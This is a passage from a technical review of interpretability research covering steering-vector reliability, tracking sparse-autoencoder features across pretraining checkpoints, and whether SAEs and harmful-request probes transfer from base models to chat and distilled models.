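Here x is the question, y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, and y⁻ is the one that doesn't. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) made vectors like this for 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They added each vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and fitted a line to the logit of y⁺ minus the logit of y⁻ as the strength changed. The vector promotes the behaviour if the slope is positive and suppresses it if the slope is negative.

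Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets nearly half the inputs had negative slopes. An average can hide these negative slopes. For example, a vector that raises the difference by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest still raises it by 1.4 on average.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues made A the answer that showed the behaviour as often as B, but some vectors still worked better when it was A and others when it was B. This explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. They also changed the prompts, for instance by adding an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average.

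Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets with the same Llama model and found that steering moved about a third of all samples the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors were more reliable when the activation differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions and the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

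*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the size of the activation difference did not predict steering quality across 50 behaviours. This need not contradict the claim above, because a large difference doesn't guarantee good separation. Two groups whose averages are 4 apart overlap heavily if each has a standard deviation of 4, while two groups whose averages are only 2 apart hardly overlap if each has a standard deviation of 0.5.

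Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. Consistent with this, *Curveball Steering* (2026) sorted activations into clusters and found that the best vector for a cluster often differed substantially from the best overall vector. Some of that difference may be noise if the clusters were small, since Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples vary widely.

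Different directions can also have similar effects. Braun and colleagues used seven kinds of prompt to make vectors for each behaviour. The vectors worked about equally well, although the cosine similarity between two of them was sometimes as low as 0.07.

These results are only indirect evidence about single features. Like the direction of the factuality probe, a steering vector may combine several features, and its effect could vary across contexts even if each feature's effect were constant.

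### One operation on different content

A feature can play the same role in every context even if its effects vary. For example, a feature that supports copying could have a diffuse cloud of effects because the word to be copied changes. Suppose removing it lowers "apple" by 2 when the model is copying "apple", and "car" by 2 when it is copying "car". Written as (change in "apple", change in "car"), the effects are (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and their cosine is 0. If we instead record the change in the word being copied and then the change in the other word, both effects are (−2, 0), and their cosine is 1.

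Hoang and colleagues give this explanation for their pointer-like features, so the diffuse clouds aren't evidence that those features change roles. The clouds do show that a fixed list of promoted tokens can't describe what such a feature does, and that adding a fixed vector may be a poor way to control copying.

However, this explanation is easy to apply too widely, because removing almost any feature that helps with a task will lower the logit of the correct answer. Consistency on that measure is therefore weak evidence that a feature performs the same operation in every context. Stronger evidence would be that replacing "apple" with "car" in an otherwise identical prompt moves the effect to "car" without changing its size.

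For steering vectors, a constant operation doesn't explain all the variation. Tan and colleagues' measure compares the answer that shows the behaviour with the one that doesn't, regardless of which letter labels each one. A vector that simply favoured the behaviour would have a positive slope every time, and the position of the answer wouldn't matter.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this more directly by changing which label stood for which answer while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models followed the new labels. The effect of steering did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the original label, which is evidence against a general signal for "the correct answer". But these steering vectors were much larger than normal changes in the models' activations, so features at their usual strengths might behave differently.

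## Following features across pretraining checkpoints

A feature's firing pattern, decoder direction and downstream effect can all change at the same time during pretraining. A researcher therefore needs a rule for matching features across checkpoints before asking whether a feature has kept its meaning.

### Three ways to follow a feature

One approach, the warm start, is to train an SAE on the first checkpoint, use its weights to initialise the SAE for the next checkpoint, and so on. The researcher then treats feature 4,000 in one SAE as the same feature as feature 4,000 in the next. This favours continuity because training starts from the existing features, so an old feature can survive at a checkpoint where an SAE trained from scratch would have learned something else. If the model stops representing the property a feature captured, the feature may also come to capture an unrelated one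 while keeping its number.

Researchers can instead train a separate SAE at each checkpoint and match the features by decoder direction or firing pattern. But SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different features even from the same model, so a feature without a match may have disappeared from the model, or the new SAE may have missed it. To tell these apart, researchers would need to train at least two SAEs on the same checkpoint as a baseline. Suppose 60% of features match between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, and 45% match between neighbouring checkpoints. Then 55% of features have no match at the neighbouring checkpoint, but 40% would have had no match even if the model hadn't changed.

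A crosscoder avoids matching by training one dictionary on all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use this form, where h^c is the activation that checkpoint c computes for a given token:

z = σ(Σ_c W_enc^c h^c + b_enc)

ĥ^c = W_dec^c z + b_dec^c

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights, but they all share one list of strengths, z. Feature i therefore has a single firing pattern and a separate decoder vector d_i^c for each checkpoint. Training minimises

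L = Σ_c ‖h^c − ĥ^c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i penalty(z_i ‖d_i^c‖)

The decoder vectors can have any length. If feature i doesn't help to rebuild the activations of checkpoint c, training shrinks d_i^c towards zero, because a longer vector would only add to the loss. The length of d_i^c therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint. Ge and colleagues also switch a feature off wherever z_i‖d_i^c‖ is below a threshold, so it can lose its weaker activations at some checkpoints. Apart from this thresholding, the crosscoder treats a feature as firing on the same tokens throughout training, so it can't detect other changes in the feature's firing pattern.

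### How every direction can move without a change in function

A shared rotation of the residual stream, like the one described in the first section, is a further problem for comparing decoder directions across checkpoints. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix. Suppose that between two checkpoints every activation h in the residual stream becomes Rh, and that the weights which write to the stream and read from it rotate to match:

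W_write → R W_write

W_read → W_read Rᵀ

Normalisation aside, each layer then reads (W_read Rᵀ)(Rh) = W_read h, as before. An SAE with encoder rows Re_i and decoder directions Rd_i fits the later checkpoint exactly as well as one with e_i and d_i fits the earlier one, and its features fire on the same tokens with the same strengths.

If two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), rotating everything by 90 degrees changes the directions to (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each feature now has a cosine similarity of 0 with its old direction, but the cosine between the two features is still 0.6, and each has the same effect on later layers as before. A low cosine between a feature's directions at two checkpoints therefore does not prove that the feature itself has changed.

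Researchers can correct for a rotation shared by all features by running both checkpoints on the same text and finding the single rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other, a method called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. They can then apply that rotation to the old decoder directions and compare them with the new ones. Any remaining movement is specific to individual features. The fit should use many varied activations. A rotation can map any six perpendicular directions exactly onto any other six, so fitting it to a handful of features would remove real changes along with the shared rotation.

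A large shared rotation may be rare. A shared rotation doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component along it, and plain gradient descent wouldn't push the model into one. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately and can introduce some rotation.

When feature directions rotate between checkpoints, matching features by firing pattern still works, but matching by decoder direction can fail completely. A crosscoder can learn a rotated direction for each checkpoint without changing the lengths of its decoder vectors. A warm-started SAE can follow a slow rotation but may lose its features in a fast one.

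### Starting each autoencoder from the last one

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) call their version of the warm start SAE-Track. Their main results come from one layer of Pythia-410M. They trained the first SAE on 300 million tokens and each later one on 5 to 15 million. To justify the method, they prove that one training step changes the activations only slightly if the learning rate is small enough. But most of the saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and later in training they used only every fifth one. Small changes could add up over 5,000 steps, and they acknowledge that widely spaced checkpoints make features harder to track.

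Token-level features fire mostly on one token, such as "century", while concept-level features fire on related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". At the start of training, the SAE finds token-level features and a lot of noise. Concept-level features begin to form in a second phase, between steps 5,000 and 11,000 in the examples. Both kinds settle in the last phase.

Xu and colleagues also read the strongest examples of 256 randomly chosen features at successive checkpoints and sorted the features' histories into three patterns. A maintaining feature is a token-level feature that keeps its token. A shifting feature moves from one token to another or to a broader concept. A grouping feature starts out noisy and comes to fire on a single token or concept.

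One feature's history resembles the "bank" example. At the start, it fires on "firm" in both "hold firm" and "oil firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its strongest examples still include both a firm mattress and a brokerage firm. By the end, they are all about companies, mostly law firms. Xu and colleagues describe this as the model learning to separate the word's meanings, though six examples from each stage are too few to establish that the feature no longer fires on firm mattresses.

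Shifting is harder to interpret. If feature 500 fires on one token at step 2,000 and on an unrelated one at step 20,000, the model may have reused a direction for something new, or SAE training may have repurposed a spare unit. With a warm start, both cases appear as one feature that changed its meaning.

Their progress measure avoids much of this difficulty. They take the tokens, typically 25, that activate a feature most strongly at the final checkpoint, each with its context. They then run earlier checkpoints on the same text and calculate

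M_i(t) = S_i(t) − S_random(t)

where S_i(t) is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these activations at checkpoint t, and S_random(t) is the same average for unrelated tokens. Only the final SAE plays a part, in choosing the tokens, so the result doesn't depend on tracking the feature through the intermediate SAEs. (A second version of the measure uses SAE strengths instead of activations and does depend on them.)

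The measure started low for concept-level features and mostly rose gradually, which suggests that the model built up these groups over time instead of in sudden jumps. For token-level features, it was high from the start. That is little evidence of learning, because even an untrained model gives similar vectors to copies of the same token. The same effect can raise the score of broader features. If 10 of the 25 tokens are "utilizing" and 15 are "utilized", half of the 300 pairs consist of the same word twice, so the score can be fairly high before the model has related the two forms.

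Choosing the tokens with the final SAE also favours a rising score. That SAE groups tokens whose activations are similar at the end of training, so their similarity will tend to be lower at any earlier checkpoint. Choosing tokens with an early SAE and following them forwards would show whether activations within the early groups become less similar as new groups form.

Xu and colleagues then compared each feature's decoder direction with its direction at the final checkpoint. The cosine similarities were mostly low at first, rose quickly in the middle phase and levelled off late in training. A feature's direction kept changing even after the feature had "formed", meaning that its label stayed the same from then on.

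A warm start tends to hold features in place, so it probably didn't create this drift. Three other causes could contribute. A shared rotation would move every direction without changing what any feature means. The labels are also coarse, so a feature could change somewhat and still keep the same label. And each SAE in the chain trains for millions of additional tokens, which can move its features even if the model stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues saw this when they continued training an SAE on a fixed model. Running the whole chain on copies of one unchanged checkpoint would measure that last effect.

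Xu and colleagues also ran the chain backwards from the final checkpoint and found similar patterns overall, so the results don't arise merely because early features filled the dictionary first. Results were broadly similar in two other Pythia models and two GPT-2 models. The main exception was a small GPT-2 whose activations nearly all pointed in the same direction briefly early in training, which disrupted the tracking.

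### Matching features by when they fire

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000, in four layers of each model. They recorded every feature's strength on 20,000 tokens and matched features one-to-one between neighbouring checkpoints, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 between their strengths.

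They call a feature persistent if its chain of matches covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. By this definition, the smaller model had 51 persistent features and the larger one had 49. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were already present. About a third were weakly active before training began, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on an untrained model learn token-level features.

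The total of 51 is hard to reconcile with another result from the same study. Among the quarter of features that fired most broadly at step 1,000 in Pythia-160M, 43% had a chain of matches that lasted to the end. With 3,198 features active at that step, this would be about 340 features, all of which meet the stated rule. One description of the persistent features suggests that they also had to contain the firing patterns of many narrower features, which might explain the difference.

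Either number is small compared with the thousands of active features, but we can't conclude that the model replaced the rest, because the SAEs had very little training. Each SAE for Pythia-160M had 49,152 features and trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, or 256,000 tokens, though the paper also gives 128,000. With 32 features active per token, each feature would activate only about 170 times on average over 256,000 tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared just 2% of its features with a well-trained one. Many chains may therefore have broken because the SAEs were undertrained.

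Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds, and the number of persistent features changed by at most 12%. The number therefore seems fairly stable, but two runs could each yield about 50 persistent features that are not the same ones.

When features seem to die during training, the model may still represent the same properties in a form that the SAE can't separate. This may have happened in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000 while the model's loss continued to improve. The activations had collapsed into far fewer dimensions, and the SAE could no longer describe them. At the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average did. Training the SAE on ten times as many tokens left 38 active features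 instead of 37.

### Are the persistent features more important?

To test whether persistent features matter more than others, Stecher and colleagues removed groups of features from all four layers at once. They compared the effect of removing the persistent features with that of removing similar numbers of "non-persistent roots" and "leaves". Roots are broad features whose firing patterns contain those of many other features, while leaves are features whose firing patterns contain no others. The table shows the increase in loss in nats, with 95% intervals in brackets. An increase of 0.9 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 60%.

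| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent features | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for persistent features and non-persistent roots overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. The difference could still be real, but the overlap makes it weak evidence that persistence matters in addition to breadth. If both estimates used the same passages, comparing the effects of the two removals on each passage would be a more sensitive test.

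Persistent features show a clear advantage in the larger model. But removing leaves from that model harms performance more than removing non-persistent roots, whereas removing leaves from the smaller model does no harm. Stecher and colleagues treat leaves as a baseline whose removal should have almost no effect. The larger model's result suggests that a feature's place in the hierarchy does not reliably indicate its importance.

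The persistent features that matter most also lack clear meanings. In Pythia-160M, 32 of the 51 persistent features had labels of high or medium confidence, such as connectives at the start of a sentence, and removing all 32 raised the loss by only 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, although the interval ran from 0.06 to 2.55. Many of those 19 fire on placeholder symbols for unreadable characters or on fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. These results offer little support for the idea that the model is built around a stable core of readable concepts.

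### Firing patterns that settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues claim that a feature's firing pattern settles much earlier than its direction. At step 1,000, the strengths of the persistent features already correlated highly with their final strengths, but their decoder directions were nearly unrelated to the final ones and approached them gradually over the rest of training.

This contrast arises partly from how the features were chosen. A feature could count as persistent only if its firing pattern was similar from one checkpoint to the next, but its direction could change by any amount. Choosing features with stable directions instead, and then checking their firing patterns, would show how much the selection contributes to the contrast.

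Independently trained SAEs can also give the same feature different directions. The study reports no comparison of decoder directions between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint, so we don't know how high the cosine similarity would be if the model hadn't changed. This variation can't easily explain the whole trend, because the SAEs at later checkpoints were trained just as independently, yet their features had directions closer to the final ones.

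To show that the later changes in direction matter, Stecher and colleagues took the SAEs for the final checkpoint and replaced the persistent features' decoder directions with those from step 1,000. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than removing the features did. They conclude that most of the features' importance comes from the gradual adjustment of their directions.

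But a shared rotation would produce the same result. In the 90-degree example, a later layer that reads the direction (0, 1) doesn't respond to the old direction (1, 0), even though the feature has the same role at both checkpoints. Inserting the old vector into the new model would remove the feature's effect and add an unrelated vector. Rotating the old directions into the final checkpoint's coordinates before inserting them would distinguish a shared rotation from a real change in the feature.

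They also tried to predict persistence from how features fire at step 1,000. Given one feature that would persist and one that wouldn't, their method ranked the persistent one higher 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. Broad firing was the best predictor. But because persistent features are so rare, only 4 of the 37 highest-ranked features in Pythia-160M persisted, so the method can't yet identify individual persistent features with much confidence.

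### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using activations from a middle layer. Judging by the lengths of their decoder vectors, most features followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the untrained model, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000.

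Most of the features that formed during training persisted. Their decoder vectors were longer than 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later.

Directions changed much more. For most features that formed during training, the decoder directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. This is partly expected, because a feature that hasn't formed yet has a very short decoder vector, whose direction means little. Directions kept turning slowly after step 1,000, though the final ones were still notably similar to those from just after it. This more informative result supports Xu and colleagues' finding that features drift after they have formed, and the crosscoder shows it without a separate SAE for each checkpoint. The comparison still doesn't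 correct for a shared rotation.

It also can't confirm that firing patterns settle early, because a crosscoder gives each feature one firing pattern by design. Suppose an early checkpoint represents "bank" with the same vector d in every sentence, while a later one uses the vector f for the financial sense and r for the river sense. A crosscoder can describe both checkpoints with two features:

| Feature | Fires on | Decoder vector, early checkpoint | Decoder vector, later checkpoint |
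|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "bank" in financial text | d | f |
| 2 | "bank" in text about rivers | d | r |

The version in the table reconstructs both checkpoints perfectly with only one active feature per token. Training should favor this version because the alternative, with one feature for the early vector and two for the later ones, takes three dictionary features instead of two. The early model then appears to have already had separate features for the two senses, but the crosscoder used the later activations to tell them apart.

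Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder won't combine unrelated features, because doing so would add errors to the reconstruction and make features polysemantic. But the mistake in the "bank" example adds no reconstruction errors, and both features look monosemantic. Someone checking only the lengths of the decoder vectors would miss the problem, which is visible at the early checkpoint because the two vectors are identical there.

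They also tested whether decoder lengths reflect what each checkpoint represents. For each feature and checkpoint, they trained a probe to predict from that checkpoint's activations alone whether the feature fires. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with decoder length, so longer vectors usually went with properties that the checkpoint represented. A probe would reveal the "bank" mistake, because the early activations don't distinguish the two senses. The strong correlation suggests that such mistakes aren't typical, though individual features could still have them.

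More complex features tended to reach full strength later. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (diverse contexts with a common theme). The correlation between a feature's rating and when it peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared roughly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model repeat an earlier sequence, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

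After a feature forms, the model can also come to depend on it more or less, even if its firing pattern stays the same. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature in Pythia-160M contributed to choosing the right verb. Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features took turns as the largest contributor as training went on.

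### From word fragments to grammatical categories

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how models learn subject–verb agreement. They compared three checkpoints at a time and estimated how much ablating each feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all three. If the effects are 4, 2 and 2, for example, the shares are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Here are some of the features they found in Pythia-1B, with shares for checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens:

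| Feature fires on | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The fragment "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the features that mattered for agreement included detectors of particular word endings. Later, the model relied more on features for grammatical categories. This shift continued after 4 billion tokens, even though accuracy had nearly stopped improving. OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed a similar change over a longer period.

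Each row of the table is a separate feature with a fixed firing pattern, so the table doesn't show token detectors becoming abstract. The "-ans" feature became less important as the feature for plural nouns became more important. Xu and colleagues' shifting features seem to show a single feature becoming broader, but their method follows a numbered unit that can change. The same development in the model could look like one changing feature in a warm-started SAE and like two stable features in a crosscoder.

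The shares also don't measure the size of the effect. A feature with shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 could have a large or tiny effect at the last checkpoint, although Bayazit and colleagues chose features with large estimated effects. A feature can persist even when its share falls, since the model may still detect "-ans" but rely on other features to choose the verb.

Bayazit and colleagues also studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. At the earliest of the three checkpoints, after 6 billion tokens, many of the important features were specific to one language, such as a detector of English main verbs. Features shared across languages at that stage mostly detected punctuation. Later checkpoints relied more on shared features for grammar and meaning, although one feature for "boss" in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish had similar shares at all three checkpoints.

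To measure this, they listed the ten most important features for agreement in each language and counted how many the lists shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 billion and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the others, and much of the overlap for Hindi came from features for punctuation and brackets.

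A crosscoder is less likely to produce false shared features of this kind than false early distinctions. If an early checkpoint had unrelated vectors for "chief" and "jefe", one feature with one decoder vector couldn't reconstruct both, so combining them would increase the loss. Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) also used SAEs to study how a bilingual model develops, but Stecher and colleagues say that this earlier work didn't track individual features. Such a study can show that a model's features become more bilingual as a group, but not whether a particular English feature became bilingual or a new feature replaced it.

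### When the output weights change

A feature's effect on the output can change even if its firing pattern and direction stay the same, because the weights that turn the last activation into logits are also still learning. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied this matrix, called the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token v is h · w_v, where h is the last activation and w_v is the token's row. Between two checkpoints, it changes by

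Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term comes from the activation, the second comes from the unembedding, and the third requires both to change. The logits alone can't show which term is responsible.

After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 preferred "is" to "are". When the step-1,000 activation was combined with the final checkpoint's unembedding, "are" scored higher. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. A researcher who judged features only by their effects on the output would have dated the appearance of this feature too late.

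He and colleagues also fitted crosscoders to the unembedding matrix, using each token's rows at 32 checkpoints in place of activations, so the method needs no text. In all three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Over roughly the same period in Pythia-160M, a token's broad word category, such as nouns for animals, became identifiable from its row.

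This overlaps with the turning point that Ge and colleagues found at step 1,000 in the middle layers. Earlier results may provide little evidence about how stable features are in a trained model, since both the features and the weights that express them are still forming.

He and colleagues then changed the timing directly by training four small models, three of which differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. Each fourfold increase in the unembedding's learning rate halved the step at which its typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. The gap between what a probe could read from the activations and what appeared in the model's output also closed sooner. The models still finished with nearly the same loss, so when a feature starts to affect the output can depend on a training setting that hardly changes final performance.

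One test by He and colleagues bears on the rotation problem. On subject–verb agreement, Pythia-1B's activations from step 1,000 gave the correct verb 80.0% of the time with their own unembedding and 92.5% with the final one. Accuracy fell to 56.6% when the researchers first rotated the final unembedding to match the early one as closely as possible. If the two checkpoints had differed only by a shared rotation, this alignment would have brought accuracy back to 80.0%, and the final unembedding would probably have done badly without it. For this task, the last layer's coordinates seem to have stayed largely the same after step 1,000, and the alignment removed something useful. Xu, Ge and their colleagues found drift in earlier layers. Stecher and colleagues' results also cover the last layer of Pythia-410M, but none of these three studies reports a similar test.

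## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, and a chat model is a base model fine-tuned to hold conversations. Because a chat model starts from its base model's coordinates, researchers can apply an SAE or a probe trained on the base model directly to the chat model. If it still works, they don't have to train a new one, and they may be able to keep the old labels.

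### What it means for a tool to transfer

An SAE transfers in one sense if it can still reconstruct activations, and in another if its features still fire on the same tokens. A probe transfers if it still separates the same classes. These can come apart. Suppose an SAE has two features with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose strengths are simply the first two coordinates. A probe reads the first coordinate and reports a harmful request when it is above 1. The base model's activation for one such request is (2, 0, 0), and fine-tuning could change it in several ways:

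| Activation after fine-tuning | Reconstruction | Active features | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 3) | Misses 69% of the squared length | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 0) | Perfect | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | Perfect | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | Perfect | 1 | 0.5 |

Only the reconstruction has failed in the top row, and only the firing pattern has changed in the next. In the bottom row, the same feature fires and the reconstruction is perfect, but the probe misses the request. If the scores of harmless requests also fell, the probe might still rank harmful requests above them, in which case a lower threshold would fix the missed detection.

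### Base dictionaries on chat models

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues reported in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* that SAEs trained on a middle layer of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked nearly as well on the chat versions as SAEs trained on the chat versions themselves. They replaced the chat model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, the base SAE preserved 98.85% of that ability and the chat SAE 99.01%, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026).

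The exception was Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning. SAEs also failed on activations of extreme length, such as those at the start-of-text token. These were less than 1% of activations but caused errors that spread, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of much of their analysis.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs on the base models with ordinary pretraining text, then ran them on the chat models processing conversations. The share of variance left unexplained rose by 7% to 8%. Fine-tuning was responsible for less than half of this rise, because about 5% appeared when the base models processed conversations and switching to the chat models added 2% to 3%. The Qwen2.5 models showed little change at either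 step, perhaps because their pretraining data already included many conversations.

SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite training on a quarter as many tokens. The gap might have been larger with equal training.

To compare firing patterns, Galichin and colleagues ran each pair of models on identical text. They kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total depending on the layer. For each token, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67.

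The low overlap between the features active before and after fine-tuning has been interpreted as feature drift, meaning that the dictionary still fits but fine-tuning has changed when its features fire. The overlap was measured only on tokens where the two models differed most, so it doesn't describe typical text. It also has no baseline. Comparing pairs of base-model activations that are as far apart as the base and fine-tuned activations would show how much the active features change from distance alone.

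In a case study of refusals in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and made the same list for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. A direction built from the chat model's list affected whether the chat model refused, while one built from the base model's list had much less effect. However, only the chat model received the requests inside a chat template, which may account for some of the difference between the lists.

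### Probes on distilled and instruction-tuned models

Tsatsos tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after a larger change to the model. He trained probes on four base models and applied them, unchanged, to two fine-tuned versions of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 reasoning model.

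Each probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, trained on the residual stream averaged over a prompt's last eight tokens. The training data came from XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, a question about how to kill a Python process is safe. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. He chose the layer using only the training groups.

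To measure rotation, he subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones in each model, then calculated the angle between the resulting directions in the base model and its successor. He first divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model, because otherwise a few coordinates with very large values would dominate the angle.

The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one:

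| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on distilled | Rotation | AUC on instruction-tuned | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The largest drop in AUC was 0.011, and the angle didn't predict the change. Somewhat larger drops are still possible. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B after distillation, the 95% interval extends to a drop of 0.045, and all the intervals are too narrow because the eight tests share most of their training data. But the probes also lost little AUC on 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, a separate benchmark, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

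Simple geometry explains much of this. Suppose the averages of the two classes are d standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, and each class is normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the classes rotate by an angle θ away from the probe, d shrinks to d cos θ. At 30 degrees, a separation of 2 becomes 1.73, and AUC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89.

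On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may be perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. The successors' own probes also scored higher than the base models' probes, so the classes had become easier to separate, which would offset some of the loss.

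Tsatsos also measured the rotation of 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most rotated about as much under distillation. This would fit the shared rotation discussed for pretraining checkpoints, but similar angles don't prove all the directions rotated together.

The probes also did poorly on OR-Bench, where their AUC on the base models was only 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for a classifier that used only the characters in the prompt. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these prompts. AUC does not reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, not on where they lie relative to the threshold.

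Thresholds didn't carry over between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Tsatsos used single prompts outside the chat format, so the results don't show whether a transferred probe would still work in a long conversation. Long conversation reversed the factuality probe even without fine-tuning.

### Drift in raw activations and in sparse features

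How much fine-tuning seems to change a model depends on whether researchers compare its activations directly or through an SAE. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did both with Gemma 3 1B, starting from Google's instruction-tuned version instead of the base model. He fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), and calling software tools. The SAE had about 262,000 features and stayed fixed throughout. These are the average cosine similarities between the original and fine-tuned models:

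| Task | Training examples | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, sparse | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
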